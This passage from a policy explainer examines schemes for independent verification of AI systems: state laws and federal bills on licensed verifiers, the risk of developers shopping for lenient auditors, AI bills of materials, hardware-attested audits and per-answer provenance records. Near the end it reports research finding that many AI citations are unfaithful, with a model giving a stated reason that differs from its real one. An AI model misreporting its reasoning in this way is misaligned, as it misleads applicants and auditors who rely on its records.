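The bill had hearings in March 2026 and was still in a House committee in May, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the 2025–26 session ends. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected it to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

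### California's two laws

California's SB 813 began with a stronger liability shield than Ohio's. The March 2025 version gave developers of certified systems immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed the bill without any shield on 9 September, although AI Frontiers had reported in July that it had failed.

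The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This rule covers more kinds of lawsuits than Connecticut's, because the harm doesn't have to be an injury or property damage. The screening firm could probably use an audit to defend itself against a discrimination claim, at least in a California court.

The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how verifiers qualify and how they can lose their status. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version, in which a state commission would have published minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the standards. Verifiers will propose their own metrics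 when they apply, so California may have no official pass mark.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a client during an audit, and members of the public can report misconduct. Legislators removed a rule from the bill that would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit.

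| | Connecticut | Ohio | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with a pilot from October 2027 | Bill, in committee in May 2026 | Law, with rules for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Effect of a pass in an injury lawsuit | The court may consider it | The court presumes the company isn't liable | Relevant but not conclusive |
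| Effect in a discrimination lawsuit | Probably none | Probably none | Relevant but not conclusive |

SB 813 is also unusual because it directly addresses repeated work. Where practicable, the agency must accept audits and reports that a company commissioned for similar requirements elsewhere, if they also meet California's. This could let the screening firm reuse part of an assessment it had paid for in Europe. Connecticut's evaluators must recommend legislation on mutual recognition with other states where it would be useful. Ohio's presumption would apply only if an Ohio-licensed verifier did the work. However, one verifier could apply for approval in all three states and use the same tests in each.

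### The proposals in Congress

The federal proposals would make verification compulsory only for the largest developers. Representative Jay Obernolte presented the first on 4 June in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft covered developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, would license the verifiers. The California committee's analysis adds that developers would have to hire a verifier twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. Under those terms, Anthropic couldn't have dropped a check that a verifier wanted, as it did with METR.

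DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that verifiers would check whether developers comply with the law and assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The second task is much harder because the verifier must judge how much risk is acceptable.

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. BillTrack50 summarises it as requiring continuing assessments of "very large frontier developers" by licensed verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, which would threaten the annual audits in a bill that Illinois's legislature passed in May. The schemes in California and Connecticut might survive, since they are voluntary for developers.

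Anthropic has moved away from licensing. In June it published a framework that would require independent evaluation and suggested that the government explore licences for evaluators. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Leaving out licences would let evaluators such as METR start at once, because the government hasn't licensed anyone yet. But the government would then have no licence to revoke if an evaluator was too lenient with the companies it evaluated, which would include Anthropic.

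Neither proposal was law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in a House committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes within weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election, although it would still need President Trump's signature. Anthropic's bill remains a leaked draft, and the company has said it will rewrite the part on state laws.

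### The credit-rating objection

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in AI Frontiers that these schemes repeat a mistake from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so agencies that gave generous ratings got more business. Weil expects AI developers to look for lenient verifiers in the same way. He thinks a liability shield makes this worse, because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the shield.

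Developers can benefit from choosing their verifier even when every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that goes to one of them has a 20% chance of an undeserved pass. A developer that tries all five and publishes only the good news has a 67% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

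A rule requiring verifiers to publish every failed attempt, with the developer's name, would largely prevent this. Ohio's bill requires verifiers to list the systems they have verified but lets them report their overall results in aggregate, so a failed attempt could stay hidden. California's law has no such rule. Connecticut requires companies to take part in a way that is "transparent to the public", which the department could interpret as including failures.

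Supporters reply that the government can punish lenient verifiers. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers answer for real-world outcomes, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice. Weil doubts that this would work, because the government would be hiring verifiers for technical expertise it lacks, and it would need that same expertise to police them properly. If it had the expertise, it could do much of the work itself.

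Weil's argument is a little too strong, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. The New York State Comptroller's staff found many potential violations in employers' bias audits without doing any of the audits themselves. But a government can also do this job badly, since the city department had missed nearly all of these potential violations.

Outcomes can also be a poor test of a verifier. Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had passed caused a material harm it was meant to prevent, unless the public interest required giving the verifier a chance to fix the problem. Suppose a careful verifier has passed 1,000 systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a harm in a year. The chance that at least one does is 63%. For a careless verifier that has passed only 20 systems, each ten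 times as dangerous, the chance is 18%. Connecticut's rule is better because officials would ask whether the harm showed a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

Verifiers are easier to judge on frequent harms, because a regulator can compare rates. If the hiring tools approved by one verifier kept missing more qualified women than those approved by another, the difference would show up within a year or two, provided somebody collected the data. The catastrophes that concern the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are very rare, so a lax verifier could keep a clean record for many years.

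Other safeguards have a more limited effect. California lets verifiers charge market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. Even so, a verifier knows that a client it fails may go elsewhere next year. Ohio's attorney general would have to be satisfied that a verifier was independent of the AI industry, and would write rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules could keep out a verifier that a developer partly owned, but the developer would still choose among the rest.

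The most direct answer to Weil would be to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. A public body could assign verifiers, or pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. Anthropic's June framework included government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one company. None of the three state schemes assigns verifiers or pays them from a shared fund.

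A smaller reward also helps, since a developer has less reason to look for a verifier that will pass it if a court can disregard the result. Weil's objection is therefore strongest against Ohio's bill and weaker against the laws that California and Connecticut passed. But a small reward may attract few companies to a voluntary scheme. A compromise suggested in the comments on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, would apply the full shield to smaller harms and a rebuttable presumption to larger ones. This would give the most seriously injured people a better chance in court, though they would still start at a disadvantage.

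Fathom and other supporters often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they lost money when buildings burned down. He thinks manufacturers' fees do little harm today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want rigorous tests. With a hiring tool, however, the employer is the buyer, while applicants suffer from its mistakes.

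Weil would make liability insurance compulsory for AI developers and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that has to pay claims has a stronger reason to be strict than a verifier that risks only its licence, but cyber insurers had that reason and still asked little of their customers. Weil accepts that having money at stake isn't enough, and that premiums won't reflect the worst catastrophes because the losses would exceed what any insurer could pay. He wants public oversight for those. His proposal is therefore more convincing for hiring tools and customer-service agents than for the risks that the federal bills address.

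### Who would be competent to verify

A licence is useful only if its holders know how to do the work. California legislators had put independent audit requirements into several AI bills since 2025, but by July 2026 none had become law with the requirement intact. In an explanation included in the Assembly committee's analysis, four business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures and rules of professional conduct. The groups were opposing a bill to regulate auditors, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem, but assurance providers told British regulators much the same.

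AI auditors have no common body of knowledge like that of accountants, who study much the same material, pass similar examinations and learn the same methods. One AI auditor might test the screening tool on 500 applications and another on 5,000, and they might disagree about whether a new language model invalidates the earlier test. They have no agreed textbook to settle either question. New York required its bias auditors to be independent but not to be qualified, which may help explain why the Ada Lovelace Institute found no robust auditing system there.

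The British government wants to build up the profession before it licenses anyone. In September 2025 its technology ministry, DSIT, announced plans for a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurers need, as steps towards professional certification or registration. This is slower than issuing licences immediately, but officials would then be able to judge a verifier against the code and framework when deciding whether to approve it.

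Being on California's register may be weaker evidence of competence than it seems. The official summary of AB 1405 mentions fees, disclosures and rules of conduct, but no examination. The register could show an employer that an auditor had promised to be independent, but not that it could tell a sound fairness test from a poor one. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's rules on reporting and independence. This makes sense because their own board already supervises them, but a licence to audit accounts is not evidence that someone understands machine learning. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year.

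Weak demand makes it harder for the profession to grow. Partnership on AI expects demand to rise as quality improves, but quality depends partly on practice, and people can't make a career of auditing AI if hardly anyone hires them. A compulsory federal scheme would solve this for the few specialists who can assess frontier models, but would do much less for those who might audit hiring tools, because the screening firm would be far too small for the law to cover.

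The most useful part of California's scheme may be the requirement that each verifier send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods. If the state publishes these summaries, verifiers could compare their approaches and gradually agree on which work best.

Even a competent verifier can check only what the developer has kept. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. If an applicant complains in March about a rejection in January, the verifier can't find out which version of the screening tool scored her unless the screening firm recorded it that day.

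## Records that other parties can check again by machine

Even a firm that keeps careful records can alter them later, so anyone who relies on them has to trust the firm. Several recent proposals are meant to reduce this reliance on trust. One standardises what an assessor examines and writes down. Others use cryptography to let anyone with the right software check whether a file, a test result or a single answer is the one the record describes.

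### Carnegie Mellon's standard assessment

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that outside experts could use on many kinds of AI system. No part of the method is automatic. Other people can recheck a judgement only if they know what the assessor judged and on what scale.

The Carnegie Mellon University researchers set five design requirements for the assessment. It should examine both the process of building a system and the outcomes. It should cover every stage and every group involved, from executives to the people the system affects. It should give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and come with evidence that it works in practice.

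The assessor first charts who was responsible for what at each stage, then interviews those people from a script and collects the data, code, models and documents. The assessor enters this material in a maturity matrix, a grid of 41 topics, and rates each topic separately for process and outcomes as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Under maintenance, for example, the process rating depends on whether the team has guidance on who should retest the system after an update, and the outcome rating depends on whether anyone does retest it. The assessor then writes up the results in a template that borrows from accountants' reports.

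The weakest rating determines the overall grade.

| Grade | Meaning | When the assessor gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access | At least one topic is impossible to rate |
| 2 | Below the industry's baseline | At least one rating is lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline but not best practice | The lowest rating is basic |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every rating is intermediate or better |

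The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already abandoned and on a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and found real problems. The tagging tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing tool had no way to learn what effect it was having.

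But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documents, so they tested only the half of the method that concerns process. Under their own rules, an assessor with so little access should apparently give a grade of 1.

They also gave six experts a short presentation and asked for comments. Most found the method complete and easy to learn. Three suggested changes for companies that use someone else's model, as the screening firm does. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment of this kind.

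Nobody has measured how often two assessors using the matrix would agree. Three of the experts expected some inconsistency, and the wording is vague enough to allow it. For instance, a team is rated basic if it has documented "some" of its processes and intermediate if it has documented "most" of them.

The grading rule makes small disagreements matter a great deal. Suppose a system deserves a 4, and an assessor has a 1% chance of wrongly marking any one of the 82 ratings as basic. The chance of getting through all 82 without a mistake is:

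0.99⁸² = 0.44

Two such assessors, working independently, would give the same overall grade only about half the time, even though each got 99% of the ratings right. The rule does stop a firm from offsetting a serious failing with good marks elsewhere, but a customer would do better to compare the individual ratings, which the report includes, than to rely on the grade.

### Bills of materials for AI

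A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. Customers use it to find out, for example, whether a newly discovered security flaw in one of those components affects them. Two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Software can read both, so a customer can compare thousands of components automatically. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary software bills of materials don't capture everything that matters about an AI system, which has led to proposals for an AI bill of materials.

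In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such a bill should contain. The entry for a model includes its name, version, producer, licence, known limitations, date of last update and any earlier model it was adapted from. The entry for a dataset includes its origin and whether it contains sensitive information. The bill also has a timestamp and its author's digital signature. The signature lets a customer check who issued the bill and whether anyone has changed it since. The performance section covers matters such as uptime, speed and resistance to manipulation, but not fairness.

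Models and datasets also get a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Anyone who applies the formula to the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Constructing a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file has changed, but not how much or whether the change matters.

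Suppose the screening firm sends an employer a new bill after moving from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Old bill | New bill | What the employer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | The old fairness results may no longer apply |
| Model hash | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing, because the firm doesn't have the model file |
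| Scoring instructions | 7c41… | 7c41… | The firm lists the same instructions as before |
| Test applications | e09b… | e09b… | A new test on this file would be comparable with the old one |

The employer's software could detect the new version and automatically request a new fairness test. Such a record would have helped the comparison of New York's bias audits, because the reports collected for it had no version numbers.

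The second row is the weak point. Under the G7 guidelines, the author of a bill writes "unknown" if they don't have the model file, so if the AI company altered the model and kept the same version name, the old and new bills would look identical. The employer also depends on the firm to list the files it really uses, because a signature proves only who made the list.

Many bills would also be missing a lot of information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and none reached 70. All the bills had the basic fields that identify a model, but only 39% named a dataset and 17% listed technical limitations. Nearly every bill had a description, but all except 211 of these were just placeholder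 text.

None of the bills of materials included an intended use. The tool probably partly explains this, since it would be strange if none of the 97,940 models came with a description of its purpose. The bills may improve if customers start asking for them, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) recommends.

### A test result signed by hardware

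A bill of materials can identify a test file, but it doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove this when the developer won't hand over its model and the auditor won't hand over its test. The developer withholds the model because it is valuable, and the auditor withholds the test because a developer that had seen the questions could train the model to answer them.

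The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what is inside. An audit has five main steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and test data.
2. The protected environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains a fingerprint of the software together with the key. The developer and the auditor check it before sending anything.
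3. The developer encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the code and data.
4. The environment decrypts the files, calculates their hashes and runs the test.
5. The hardware signs a second attestation, which ties the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. The environment publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later use the model in a similar environment, which rejects any model whose hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the model, its test result, the question and the answer. If the screening tool worked this way and the firm kept the records, the firm could prove in March which model had scored an applicant in January.

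The screening firm couldn't set this up alone, because only the AI company has the model file. Both companies would also need to know the cost. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small Llama model from Meta and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They measured cost and speed in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
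|---|---|---|
| Protected environment on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without protection | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU) without protection | $0.12 | 202 |

The protected test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, according to the measurements in the paper's table. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary ones, but they haven't built it.

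At the prototype's rates, a test of 2,000 applications with 1,500 tokens each would cost $174 and take about 19 days on one machine. On the unprotected GPU, the same test would cost $3.60 and take about four hours. The extra $170 or so is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that an outside audit of a leading AI company might cost. The delay is a bigger problem, though splitting the work across several machines could shorten it.

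Model size is a bigger obstacle. The researchers had to compress their model to fit it into the protected memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, although other settings differed too. The researchers suggest that a developer could have a compressed model tested and treat the result as a valid approximation for the full model. That seems risky for a hiring tool, because slightly different scores near the cut-off can change who gets through. The protected GPUs available in 2025 also couldn't work together, so they couldn't run any model too large for a single GPU.

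### What the signature leaves unproven

Suppose the AI company and an auditor run the fairness test this way, with the firm's scoring instructions and cut-off included in the code. The signed result is a recall of 80% for men and 76% for women.

| What the employer wants to know | Whether the signed record settles it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the result since the test? | Yes, if the signature is valid |
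| Did the result come from this model, code and data? | Yes, if the hashes match |
| Is the same model scoring applicants today? | Only if it also runs in protected hardware |
| Did the company test other versions and keep quiet about the results? | No |
| Were the recruiters right about who was qualified? | No |
| Do the test applicants resemble the employer's own? | No |
| Is a gap of four percentage points acceptable? | No |

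The checks would also miss a mistake in the code. If the code counted a missing score as a pass, the hardware would sign the wrong recall figure, and every later check would confirm that the figure was authentic.

The employer can't look for such mistakes itself, because under this scheme only the auditor and the regulator see the code and the test applications. These are kept secret so that the developer can't train on them. The employer no longer has to trust the developer about the result, but it has to trust the auditor and the regulator about whether the test was the right one.

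It also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack protected environments. Running the same test on hardware from different makers would make a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model and the test data.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes combining such evidence into a signed certificate that regulators' and insurers' software could read as permission to operate. Each jurisdiction would still have to choose the pass marks.

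### Records for single answers

A tool can do well on a test and still be wrong about a particular applicant. Two proposals from 2026 would therefore attach a checkable record to each answer.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, sorts the claims an AI agent makes into four types, each with its own check. If the screening tool writes that an applicant has six years' experience, that is a measurement claim, and a program can compare the number with the source record. A quotation from the résumé is a citation claim, and the program can look for the quoted words. The record includes a hash of the source, so the check fails if someone later edits the résumé. An inference claim might be that the applicant meets the job's requirements, and an analogy claim might be that she resembles people the employer has hired before.

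The first two checks give the same result every time. The other two may need a language model's judgement, and then an auditor can only rerun it and see whether the result changes. Some passes also mean very little. If an analogy claim doesn't record how similar the two cases are, the protocol marks it as verified as long as the program can calculate any similarity.

New York's Local Law 144 requires an annual audit of how groups fare overall. Kadaboina wrongly includes it among the many laws that he argues already require a record of each decision that an auditor can check again. The evidence for his protocol, Pramāṇa, is mostly about its internal logic. An exhaustive check of 38,563 possible states found no violations of its rules, and the software passed 84 tests. Kadaboina also ran a pilot in which language models reviewed solutions to 100 programming problems. Their false-positive rate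 differed by about 40 percentage points between two sets of problems, which is a reason to be wary of AI reviewers, but he acknowledges that the pilot doesn't validate Pramāṇa. He is the only author, and he reports no trial by anyone else.

The other proposal, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), has more results, many of them bad. It specifies a record that links each claim in an answer to a particular version of its source. If the system couldn't measure something, the record must give the reason instead of a made-up number. Both authors work for the organisation that develops the system they tested, and nobody has independently repeated their experiments.

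The best result was that the system assigned 137 of 150 questions to the right subject area, which doesn't show whether its answers were well supported. A method meant to make the model answer from one selected source failed in all 15 test cases. Two automatic checks were meant to distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. Both scored 0.008 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, which suggests a systematic fault.

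A more worrying fault for anyone who relies on such records is that, in 118 of 221 selected cases, the software cut out the passage containing the answer before the model could read it. A record that listed the retrieved document would have pointed to text the model never saw. After a repair, the passage was present in all 221 cases, but the authors did not check whether the answers improved. Two programs for checking the records agreed with each other on two artificial examples, but a record from real use was not accepted.

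Ozturk and Aydiner acknowledge that a complete, signed record can describe a wrong answer. They also cite research in which up to 57% of the citations in some AI answers were unfaithful, meaning the model had apparently reached its answer first and found a source afterwards. A record could therefore cite an applicant's lack of a qualification as the reason for her low score, and pass every check, even if the model had marked her down for a career gap.
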